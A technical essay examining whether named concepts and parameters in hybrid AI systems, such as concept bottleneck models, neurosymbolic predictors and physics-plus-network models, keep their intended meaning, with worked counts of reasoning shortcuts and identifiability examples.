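# Do the hand-written parts of hybrid AI systems stay interpretable as the learned parts grow?

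## The four kinds of system and what it means for a named part to keep its meaning

Hybrid AI systems combine parts that people write with parts that learn from data. The hand-written part may be a logic rule, a physical equation, a list of visible attributes or a short program. The learned part is a neural network, a large function whose numerical settings are tuned during training until its outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers build these systems for several reasons, including enforcing safety rules and getting good results from small datasets, but a large part of the appeal is that people can read them. Nobody can look at the millions of numbers inside an image classifier and see why it gave a particular answer, whereas the meaning of a variable called `red_light` seems obvious. But the name is accurate only if the network has learned to make the variable track red lights, and naming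 it `red_light` does not affect what the network learns.

### Four families

The concept bottleneck model is the easiest of the four kinds to picture. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. A network called the concept extractor first turns the photograph into 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A much simpler function called the inference layer then picks the species from the attributes alone, in this case using a weighted sum of them for each species. Each attribute is a concept, which means a named variable in the model that should stand for something a person recognises. People write little of this model. They choose the 112 names and supply the attribute labels for training, while the extractor and the weights are learned from data.

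In a neurosymbolic predictor, people write the inference layer as well. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example. A network takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability for each of the concepts `pedestrian`, `red_light` and `green_light`. A fixed logic rule then stops the car if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to `red_light` and 0.2 to `pedestrian`. If the two are treated as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.92. The network is the only learned part, and it commonly learns from the correct driving decision alone, without labels showing which images contain a red light.

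A probabilistic program is code that describes, using random steps, how data could have come about. A toy program for a clinic might have two lines. The first gives a patient pneumonia with probability 0.1. The second draws the patient's temperature from a normal distribution with a mean of 39 °C with pneumonia or 37 °C without it, and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Running the program generates made-up patients. Inference works backwards from an observed temperature to the unseen cause, and by Bayes' rule a reading of 38.5 °C raises the probability of pneumonia from 10% to about 86%. People wrote every line of this program, but a neural network can replace a line that is too hard to write. For example, no one can state pixel by pixel how pneumonia changes a chest x-ray, so a developer might use a network that takes the value of `pneumonia` and a few dozen unnamed random numbers and draws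 the image. The variable `pneumonia` is still in the code, but that doesn't establish how much it affects the image, because the unnamed numbers could come to encode the disease too.

A structured world model predicts what happens next using explicit objects, relations or program code, whereas an ordinary video predictor goes directly from one grid of pixels to the next. For a billiard table, people might specify that the scene consists of balls, that each ball has a position, a velocity and a mass, and that only balls in contact affect one another. One network would fill in those values from video, and another would learn how a collision changes them. The number in the slot called `mass` would be whatever number helps predict the rebound.

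The hand-written part ranges from the bird model's bare vocabulary to the clinic program's full account of how the data arise. In all four families, at least one learned number has a name that a person chose.

### An old worry about names

Programmers had trouble with names well before neural networks supplied the values. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which complained of what he called wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has begged the question, and would do better to call it G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out any part of understanding. McDermott proposed the same discipline for data. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) retells his example of a program that records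 happiness as a state of mind by linking two tokens, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second token is renamed G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but a reader no longer sees any knowledge of happiness in it.

The symbols McDermott criticized were empty tokens, but a network sets the value of `red_light` from camera images. Renaming it G0034 would still not change how the car drives, but an investigator could feed the network thousands of images, note when G0034 comes on, and see whether "red light" is the name she would have picked.

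In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked what could connect a token to the world in the first place. He defined a formal symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on their shapes. People can read meanings into the tokens, but those meanings are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. He sketched a hybrid solution in which feature detectors, many of them learned, would pick out whatever reliably separates horses from mules and donkeys in the sensory input. The symbol "horse" would then name the detected category. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features.

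Today's hybrids resemble that sketch, with one important difference. For Harnad, the detector came first and the symbol grew out of it. He did not expect engineers to build a separate symbolic module and later connect it to sensors, but a neurosymbolic predictor has such a module. Its names and rules are written first, and training can then settle on any detector that makes the rules' answers correct, even if the detector assigns the wrong meanings to the symbols. Marconato and colleagues call these cases reasoning shortcuts. They add that programmers are likely to overlook the danger, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol does mean what its author intended. Someone who writes a program to add two digits will define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, and would hardly expect a trained network to use the first ten for the right digit, though the sum is the same either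 way.

### Readable rules and accurate names

People call a system interpretable because they can read the rule that turns concept values into an answer, or because the symbols in that rule stand for the things they are named after. The car's stop rule is readable even if `red_light` responds to something other than a red light.

Debot and Marra (2025) draw a related distinction in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They study concept bottleneck models with an added side channel, an unnamed path that carries extra information from the input to the answer. They call such a model functionally interpretable if a person can follow its last step, as with a linear layer, a logic rule or a small decision tree. They call it representation interpretable if its predictions derive only from units that are themselves interpretable. They imagine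 a model with a single unnamed neuron beside its concepts and a linear layer on top. If the neuron encodes the answer, a person can still read the linear layer but learns only that the answer came from the neuron. In their opposite case, the neuron holds a dummy value and a neural network combines the concepts. All the information then comes through named variables, but nobody can follow how the network combines them.

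Representation interpretability is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Debot and Marra count a concept as interpretable because people supplied labels for it in training, and they assume in a footnote that developers have already dealt with leakage, the information a concept's value carries beyond what its name describes. Given that assumption, representation interpretability covers only whether unnamed information bypasses the named variables, and leaves open whether those variables represent what their names describe.

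### Four tests

Four tests separate the ways in which a named part can keep or lose its meaning:

- The fit test: the variable takes the value that its name calls for. `red_light` is high when a red light is in view and low when none is.
- The purity test: the variable carries nothing else. To someone who already knows whether there is a red light, the exact value gives no further information about the image.
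- The path test: the prediction passes through the variable, with no way around it.
- The intervention test: when a person sets the variable by hand, the output changes as the name implies.

Fit is the easiest to measure, provided that labels exist. The bird extractors of Koh and colleagues got only about 3% of attributes wrong, but the researchers had cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled black-winged. An extractor could therefore score well by recognising a crow and filling in the usual attributes of crows, whereas the design is meant to identify the species from its attributes. Plain accuracy is also misleading when a concept is rare, because a variable that never comes on is nearly always right. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole,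 Passerini and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well the variable's value ranks positive cases above negative ones.

A variable can fit its name and still fail on purity. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains this using mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the true concept, Z the variable that should hold it, and X the input. Training for concept accuracy increases I(Z;C) but doesn't limit what else Z may reveal. In the worst case, Z could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. Purity also requires I(Z;X|C) = 0, meaning that once C is known, Z reveals nothing more about X.

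A concept can carry extra content because its value is usually a real number. Values of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "yes", but the difference between them can encode something unrelated. In an illustration from Debole and colleagues, a classifier of celebrity photographs encodes the name of a basketball team inside the concept "young", because the team helps it label the person as male. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures it as surplus mutual information for each concept.

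In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the path test to classify methods. They call a method intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical computation path, so that changing them changes the output. They also include models with side channels, which they treat as giving up part of this property for better performance.

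A comparison model from Koh and colleagues is the clearest example of passing one test and failing another. They trained a "multitask" network to predict both a bird's attributes and its species. It had the lowest species error of any model they compared, 16.2% against 19.9% for the best bottleneck model. But the attributes are a second output, and the species prediction does not depend on them. The network could fit every attribute perfectly, but a birder who corrected the wing colour from black to red would still get the same species prediction.

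Koh and colleagues valued the bottleneck design mainly because it allows intervention. In their second task, the model predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from knee x-rays and used them to grade the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct the value and watch the grade change. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Intervention tests only how the model behaves. If swelling is a good sign of arthritis but doesn't cause it, editing `swelling` should still change the predicted grade.

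In one version of the same experiments, the researchers trained the extractor and inference layer together and gave the concepts very little weight. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones then raised the error slightly, because the inference layer had adapted to values that only loosely matched the concepts' names. Interventions also helped less when the inference layer was linear than when it was a small neural network, although the models had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that interventions will help, so they need to be tested directly.

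Impurity also makes it unclear what value to write into the variable. In the bird models, whose concepts are unbounded scores, the researchers used the 5th percentile of the training scores for "no" and the 95th for "yes". Almudévar and colleagues object that if the score contains information beyond the concept, the concept alone cannot determine what the score should be. Overwriting the score may change that other information along with the wing colour.

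### What grows when a system grows

A developer can enlarge the neural network by adding layers and parameters. A bigger extractor can recognise a concept more reliably, but it can also pack more information into the concept's value, so the effect on fit and purity has to be measured by experiment. The developer can also add training data. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as a standard network trained on all of it, but they found no such advantage on the birds. The list of concepts can grow too, from ten clinical signs to 112 attributes and far beyond. A longer list leaves less for unnamed information to add, but someone has to define every entry, and a person who wants to check a prediction has more to read.

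The learned part can also take over more of the predictive load, meaning the share of the system's accuracy that depends on it, while the network, the dataset and the concept list all stay the same size. For models with a side channel, Debot and Marra measure this directly. They replace the side channel's content with something that does not depend on the input, such as its average behaviour over the training set, and count how often the prediction stays the same. A score of 100% means that the side channel never changed an answer. (By the bound they rely on, a test set of 1,000 inputs pins the score down to about four percentage points either way; they print two, which looks like a slip.)

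A model can rely on an unnamed neuron even when its named concepts contain everything the task needs. Debot and Marra give the example of a task in which the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gives it. Suppose the concepts c₁ and c₂ are each 0 or 1, and an unnamed neuron z is 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise. Then the sum c₁ + c₂ − 2z is always right. The developer chose a linear layer so that people could read it, and this choice moved part of the computation to an unnamed neuron.

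## Theory: can correct answers fix what a named concept stands for?

When the neurosymbolic car learns without concept labels, only the stop rule connects the variable `red_light` to red lights, because the network has to produce values that the rule turns into the right decision. This rule is simple enough that we can work out by hand whether that requirement determines the variable's meaning.

### What training rewards

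Write x for the image, y for the decision, and c for a full set of concept values, such as `red_light` = 1 and `pedestrian` = 0. The concept extractor gives each possible c a probability p(c|x). The hand-written rule is a function β that turns c into a decision. The model's probability for a decision is the total probability of all the concept values that lead to it:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x), summed over every c with β(c) = y

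Training adjusts the network to maximize log p(y|x) for the correct decisions. This value depends only on the total probability of each decision. The network can therefore move probability from "red light, no pedestrian" to "pedestrian, no red light" without changing log p(y|x), since both lead to "stop".

Let g be the image's true concept values. Assume that g can always be determined from the image, with no pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, and that each g has one correct decision. An extractor that always reports the same values for the same g amounts to a map α from true values to reported values. It gets every training decision right exactly when β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The intended map leaves g unchanged, and Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as any other map that meets this condition.

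An extractor can also be inconsistent. For example, it might report some red lights as pedestrians and others correctly. In probabilistic predictors like this one, every inconsistent extractor with perfect answers is a weighted mixture of consistent ones with perfect answers. If the intended map is the only consistent one that gives perfect answers, no inconsistent extractor can give perfect answers, so it is enough to count the consistent maps that do.

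### Counting the solutions

Suppose that the training images cover all four combinations of red light and pedestrian.

| Really in view | Correct decision | Reports that lead to it | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both | 3 |

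The choice in each row is independent of the others, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps give perfect decisions, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, each group of M combinations of concept values that share an answer multiplies the count by M^M. If engineers add stop signs as a third reason to stop, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the count rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

One of the 27 maps outputs a red light and no pedestrian, whichever hazard is present. The decision still passes through the named variables, and setting `red_light` by hand still stops the car, so an extractor that learns this map passes the path and intervention tests. It fails the fit test, but running that test requires concept labels, which nobody collected. Marconato and colleagues imagine engineers reusing such an extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then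 drive on with a pedestrian in the road, because the extractor would output only a red light.

The count gives the number of equally good solutions, but not how likely training is to find each one. Training may favour some maps over others for reasons unrelated to the rule. It may well find the intended map, and the theory shows only that correct answers can't guarantee that it will.

### Four ways to narrow the choice

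Marconato and colleagues say the number of solutions depends on four factors: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the maps the network can learn, and the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

Concept labels add a penalty to the loss for wrong concept values. Suppose annotators label the concepts in images that show only a pedestrian. That row of the table now has a single option, and 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 maps remain. If they also label images that show only a red light, 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 remain. The network then names each hazard correctly when it appears alone, but it can still leave one out when both appear. Only labels for images that show both bring the count down to 1. The labeling work grows quickly, because the number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no concept the developer adds.

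The developer can instead use a penalty that needs no labels, by training a second network to rebuild the image from the concept values and penalizing its errors. The image can't be rebuilt if two different situations produce the same values, so the three "stop" situations need three different sets of values. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 maps, one of which swaps the two names.

Restricting the network achieves more in this example. Suppose it computes `red_light` only from the part of the image around the traffic light, and `pedestrian` only from the road. Each variable can then match what is in its part of the image, take the opposite value, always be 1 or always be 0, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible maps. When there is no hazard the car must go, so both variables must be 0. When there is only a red light, the view of the road is still empty and `pedestrian` is still 0, so the car stops only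 if `red_light` is 1. By the same argument, `pedestrian` must be 1 when there is only a pedestrian, which leaves 1 map. But something has to find the traffic light and the road first. Marconato and colleagues point out that this takes hand-drawn boxes, which driving datasets seldom have, or a separate object detector, which introduces its own errors.

Even with separate evidence, gaps in the data can make a shortcut possible again. If pedestrians in the training images appear only at red lights, no image requires `pedestrian` to be 1, so a second map in which it is always 0 also fits the data. A car using that map makes no mistakes until someone steps out while the light is green.

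A few well-chosen examples can force a network to learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns from only two examples, that a 4 and a 5 make 9 and that a 2 and a 3 make 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 2 as 4 and the 3 as 1, and still get both sums right. Adding a pair of 5s labelled 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and the first sum then forces it to read 4 correctly too. Adding a 3 and a 5 labelled 8 does the same for 3, and therefore for 2.

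A rule that gave a different answer for every combination of concepts would leave no shortcuts, but most useful rules have fewer answers than there are situations. Adding a second rule over the same concepts can help. Suppose the developer also trains the extractor on the ambulance's emergency decisions, where only a pedestrian requires a stop. The car stops and the ambulance goes only when there is a red light and no pedestrian, so the extractor has to report that situation correctly. "Pedestrian only" and "both" still lead to the same pair of decisions, so the extractor can report either of them as itself or as the other, which leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 maps. All four get `pedestrian` right every time. They can get `red_light` wrong only when a pedestrian is present, and then its value affects neither decision.

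Some rules have a symmetry that remains even with complete data and separate evidence. The XOR rule, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1, so a network that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gets the right answer.

### Checking a rule before training

The symmetry in XOR is easy to spot, but symmetries in larger sets of rules can be harder to see. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for them as a constraint satisfaction problem. The unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs, and the constraints come from the rules. The rules fix the meanings if exactly one assignment satisfies all the constraints.

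An obvious way to check whether the rules fix the meanings is to swap two meanings and see whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that every swap fails if the intended assignment is the only one-to-one solution. But every swap can also fail when there are other one-to-one solutions. Suppose three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Any swap breaks a rule, but moving every meaning one step around the circle gives 1, 2, 0, which satisfies them all.

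A computer can search for a second solution, but the researchers show that deciding whether one exists is hard in the worst case (deciding that there is none is coNP-complete). Once a program finds a shortcut, it can quickly verify it, but no known method quickly rules out shortcuts for every set of rules.

When shortcuts exist, a few labels may be enough to rule them out. With r possible meanings and k shortcuts, identifying the intended assignment takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, and at most one for each output whose meaning is in doubt. In one example, four outputs should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require the outer two to add up to 3 and the inner two to add up to 3. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, so at least log₄ 8 = 1.5 labels are needed, which rounds up to two. Two are enough, because if the first output means 0 the last must mean 3, and one more label settles the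 order of the inner pair. These figures are low because they assume one-to-one assignments, in which the network has already sorted its inputs into the right groups and only the names are in doubt. The driving extractor can also put pedestrians and red lights in the same group, and then renaming cannot separate them.

### When training sets the inference layer too

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to concept bottleneck models, whose inference layer is not fixed in advance.

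With no concept labels and an inference layer that can be any function from the four possible reports to "go" or "stop", the driving task has 216 solutions. Four such functions send one report to "go" and three to "stop", and each works with 1 × 3³ = 27 maps, giving 108 solutions. Six functions send two reports to each decision, and each works with 2 × 2³ = 16 maps, giving 96. Four send three reports to "go" and one to "stop", and each works with 3 × 1³ = 3 maps, giving 12.

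Eight of these solutions are harmless. They swap the two variables or reverse the meaning of 0 and 1, and the inference layer undoes the change, so a person who inspects the model can correct the names. Bortolotti and colleagues count such cases as having the intended meaning, and call the rest joint reasoning shortcuts. This example has 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed. For the task of deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, they report 64 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 100,000 joint ones.

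Their main example uses the same task with all ten digits, but the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can learn to assign 1 to every odd digit and 0 to every even digit, then subtract the second value from the first. Two even or two odd digits give 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, so every training answer is right. An even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. Both the concepts and the rule are wrong, but their errors cancel out on the training data.

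Full concept labels, like those Koh and colleagues used for birds, rule out a wrong extractor but not a wrong inference layer. If two concepts nearly always occur together, the layer can rely on either one, regardless of which actually determines the answer. Bortolotti and colleagues do prove that if there are no joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. The proof requires that the layer gain nothing by dividing probability among concept values that lead to different answers, a condition that many popular designs meet.

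### Why high confidence is no reassurance

If the data doesn't determine what a concept means, the extractor could at least warn the user by giving the concept a middling probability. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines the ideal as equal probability for all the concept values that the data doesn't distinguish. For an image labeled "stop", "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both" would each get a probability of 1/3, so the pedestrian and the red light would each have a probability of 2/3.

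Most neurosymbolic predictors can't represent this because they treat the concepts as independent given the image. They output one probability per concept and multiply, as in the calculation that gave 0.92 for the car. If both probabilities are 2/3, the chance of no hazard is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the model gives "stop" a probability of only 8/9. Training pushes the probability of "stop" towards 1, which it can reach only if the probability of one of the two concepts reaches 1. The extractor ends up giving a probability of 1 to either a pedestrian or a red light, although nothing in the training data favours either.

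*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that an independent model satisfies a rule perfectly only if it assigns probability 1 to some concept values that alone guarantee the rule. A follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), shows that such models can represent uncertainty between shortcuts only in rare cases, essentially when the uncertain concepts don't affect the answer. In its experiments, an independent model trained on XOR gave correct answers in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it had learned the reversed digits with high confidence. A network that gave a probability to each pair of digits, trained with a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly, correctly put about 0.5 on each of the two possible readings.

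Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that the excess certainty comes from applying neurosymbolic methods improperly. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem in that paper has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately. If a 1 means "no hazard", the problem is the same as the stop rule, because the answer is "stop" unless both digits are 1. The results also match the counts above. A network that read each digit from its own image got 99.9% of the concepts right, while one that took in both images together and scored each pair of digits got 69%, even though the two networks' answers were equally accurate.

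The dispute conflates two design choices: reading each concept from separate evidence, and multiplying separate probabilities. Reading each concept from separate evidence reduces the number of solutions from 27 to 1. If the network sees the whole image, multiplying separate probabilities leaves all 27, because each solution maps images to definite values, which independent outputs can represent. Multiplication only prevents the network from expressing uncertainty among those solutions. A third design in the 2025 experiments, which predicts one digit and then uses it to help predict the other, could do well at either task but needed a different loss for each. The loss that gave 99.9% concept accuracy on the disguised stop rule left the network overconfident on XOR, and the loss that largely removed the overconfidence reduced concept accuracy on the stop rule to 89%.

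Developers can also drop the independence assumption. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) stresses that independence is a modelling choice and that the results apply only to models that impose it. In the language DeepProbLog, for example, developers can link concepts through shared causes. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this, but note that the programs in common benchmarks leave such links out.

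### Does scale remove the ambiguity?

More images of the same four situations would not reduce the count of 27 maps, because that count already assumes unlimited images of each. New data help if they include a new combination, such as the pair of 5s, or if the intended map is already the only solution and the network has not yet found it.

Marconato and colleagues report a result by Wang and colleagues for tasks where one network reads each input separately. Enough data will bring the concept error as low as the developer likes, though perhaps slowly, if the rule gives a different answer for each digit when all the inputs show that digit. Addition meets this condition because two 4s make 8 and two 5s make 10, but XOR does not because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. With two inputs, the guaranteed limit on concept error shrinks with the square root of the answer error, so cutting the answer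 error by a factor of 100 lowers that limit only by a factor of 10.

A more flexible network can make the problem worse. The restricted extractor could learn only one of the 27 maps, but a network that combines evidence from the whole image can learn all of them. The larger network may still learn the intended map, but getting the driving decisions right no longer requires it.

Pretraining is more promising. Marconato and colleagues expect that networks trained on huge numbers of captioned images have already learned to separate common objects, colours and shapes, because the captions mention them. Such features should make the intended concepts easier to learn. But even when pedestrians and red lights have separate features, the final layer can attach the name `red_light` to the pedestrian feature as easily as to the right one, and the car would drive the same way. To help the network learn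 the right match, a developer could have a pretrained image-and-text model label which images contain a red light, and train on those labels. However, Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models misidentified even basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still need some human labels to find out.

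## Theory: probabilistic programs and equations that share the work with a neural network

The driving rule allowed 26 wrong sets of meanings for its two concepts. An equation usually has parameters that can take any value, so when a network corrects the equation's errors, infinitely many wrong values can fit the data perfectly.

### A spring and a residual

Suppose an engineer stretches a spring by a distance x and measures the force y. She writes down Hooke's law, which makes the force proportional to the stretch, and adds a network to supply whatever the law leaves out:

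y = θx + r(x)

Here θ is the stiffness of the spring, and r is the residual, the learned term that accounts for what the named part misses. Some river-flow models have this form, and some language models add a residual channel to a layer of named concepts. Suppose this spring gets stiffer as it stretches, so the real force is 2x + x² for stretches x between 0 and 1. The engineer wants to know the stiffness for small stretches, which is 2.

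If the network can represent any curve, every value of θ fits. With θ = 5 the network learns r(x) = x² − 3x, and with θ = −40, which is physically absurd, it learns r(x) = x² + 42x. Both models predict the same force at every stretch, so more measurements would not show which θ is right. In statistical terms, θ is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the training objective do not determine a unique value for it.

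An obvious remedy is to make the network do as little as possible. The average squared size of the residual over the range is

∫₀¹ ((2 − θ)x + x²)² dx = (2 − θ)²/3 + (2 − θ)/2 + 1/5

This is smallest at θ = 2.75, where it equals 1/80, compared with 1/5 at the true value of 2. Only one θ gives the minimum, so the stiffness is now identifiable, but the estimate is 37.5% too high because the straight line also fits part of the curve. The estimate also depends on how far the engineer stretched the spring. For stretches from 0 to b, the same calculation gives θ = 2 + 3b/4, which is 2.075 if she stops at 0.1 and 3.5 if she continues to 2.

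The intervention test would not reveal the error, because raising θ by 1 while holding the residual fixed adds x to the predicted force, as extra stiffness should, whether θ started at 2 or 2.75.

### What happened with imperfect simulators

Statisticians worked on this problem long before the current hybrids. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed fitting a computer simulation to measurements with an added term for the gap between the simulation and reality. They described this term, now called model discrepancy, with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice* recounts that commentators on their paper doubted that anyone could estimate physically meaningful constants with a biased simulator.

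Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested the idea on a toy machine, and O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, reports the numbers. In the simulator, the work done is βx, where x is the effort put in. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the simulator to unlimited data without a discrepancy term gives a β of 0.605 if the efforts run from 0.1 to 2, and 0.529 if they run from 2 to 6. Collecting more data reduced the uncertainty but did not correct the error. With 91 observations in the higher range, the estimate was 0.528 with an uncertainty of 0.007, so it was off by about 17 times that uncertainty.

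Adding the Gaussian process widened the range of plausible values, but the range still excluded 0.65, and more data did not narrow it. More data did improve predictions inside the observed range, but predictions beyond it were poor because the data contained no information about the discrepancy there. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, show theoretically that, under their assumptions, the method's predictions converge on the real response even though its parameter estimates can be unreasonable.

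Because the data don't determine which of the values is correct, the method's estimates depend on the assumptions about the discrepancy. According to *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021), they depend on the covariance function, which determines what kind of curve the Gaussian process favours. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) adds that this influence can persist however much data people collect. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) concludes that users should not expect the fitted parameters to have a physical interpretation when the simulator is imperfect.

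That doesn't matter for some purposes. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, which have true values that people want to know, from tuning parameters, which people adjust until the model fits. An engineer who only needs forces for stretches between 0 and 1 can treat θ as a tuning parameter and ignore its value, but then she can't use it as evidence that the model is transparent.

Knowledge about the discrepancy did recover the true β. O'Hagan required the friction loss to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to be growing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The same kind of knowledge solves the spring problem. The slope of the residual at x = 0 is 2 − θ, so if the engineer knows that Hooke's law is exact for tiny stretches, the slope must be 0 and θ must be 2. But if a hidden second spring contributed 0.5x to the force, the main spring's stiffness would be 1.5, while every measurement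 would be the same and her condition would still give 2. She would have to learn about the second spring from something other than these measurements.

### Rules for dividing the work

Most recent hybrids use general rules that require no such knowledge of the particular system. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) introduced APHYNITY in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*. It minimizes the size of the residual while still requiring the model to fit the data. They prove that under mild conditions there is exactly one solution, and that its physical part is the member of the chosen family of equations closest to the true dynamics (their projection onto that family). In the spring example, 2.75x is the closest straight line through the origin to 2x + x².

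The closest equation has the right parameters if the missing physics does not resemble the equation. One of their tests nearly meets this condition. The hand-written equation describes a pendulum without friction, and the network has to supply the friction. Gravity's pull depends on the pendulum's angle, and friction depends on its speed. The pendulum passes through each angle in both directions, so the product of the two forces averages to nearly zero over a full swing. Changing the gravity term therefore does little to imitate friction. The frictionless equation alone got the pendulum's period wrong by 13.2%, and adding the penalized network reduced the error to 4.0%.

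In a simulated chemical reaction, fitting the incomplete equation alone gave parameters with an average error of 67.6%. Adding a network with no penalty reduced the error to 6.4%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 2.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the network model the missing chemistry. An unpenalized network can in principle compensate for any parameter values, but training can still stop near good ones.

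A large residual can also be a useful warning that the equation is missing something. In the pendulum test, the residual's squared size fell from 132 to 8.5 when the researchers added friction to the equation. But researchers can't use its size to tell whether a parameter is right, since in the spring example the residual is 16 times smaller at the wrong stiffness than at the right one.

Semi-structured regression, which combines readable linear terms with a network, uses orthogonality instead. After each pass through the network, the software subtracts from its last hidden layer everything that a linear combination of the named inputs could produce. The network can no longer supply a multiple of x, and *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear part identifiable. The software paper *deepregression* (2021) illustrates the method with 1,000 points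 generated as 2x plus random noise, where the network also receives x. The true relationship in that example is linear, so the best coefficient is close to the true 2. For the spring, the coefficient is ∫xy dx / ∫x² dx = (11/12)/(1/3), or 2.75 again. The two values agree because a residual is smallest when it contains no multiple of x.

One could defend 2.75 by redefining θ as the slope of the best-fitting straight line. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* discusses a target of this kind, the value that minimizes the squared distance between the model and the real system. This is a valid quantity, but it should not be called "stiffness for small stretches."

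Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, want a hybrid to fail visibly when its physics is wrong. They propose that the residual must be unable to imitate either the equation or the effect of changing the equation's parameters. Their example is a pendulum that a motor pushes back and forth in a sine wave. The hand-written equation is a linear approximation, which always responds at the frequency of the push. Their residual can produce only odd multiples of that frequency, from three up. Waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over a long enough time, so the residual can't reproduce the equation's output.

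With a moderate push, the residual cut the prediction error on new data from about 12% to 6%. With a large push, the linear equation no longer holds, and the error stayed near 90% with or without the residual. Kuang and Lin count this as a success, since an unrestricted network might have fitted the data and hidden the equation's failure. But the orthogonality holds only for sine-wave pushes of one chosen strength, and it doesn't guarantee the right parameter. When Kuang and Lin refitted the damping after subtracting the residual, it changed by 0.00030, which they also report as 0.047%. Together, those figures imply an estimate of about 0.64, while the simulated pendulum's damping for small swings was 0.5.

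Other developers cap the network's output. Baier, Boukhers and Staab (2021), in *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction*, do this for ships and quadcopters and report no loss of accuracy compared with existing deep learning methods. The cap guarantees that every prediction stays close to the physical model's, which is valuable to an operator, but it does little to help find a parameter's true value. If the spring's residual must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, a perfect fit requires a θ between about 2.80 and 2.89, and the true value allows a perfect fit only when the cap reaches 1.

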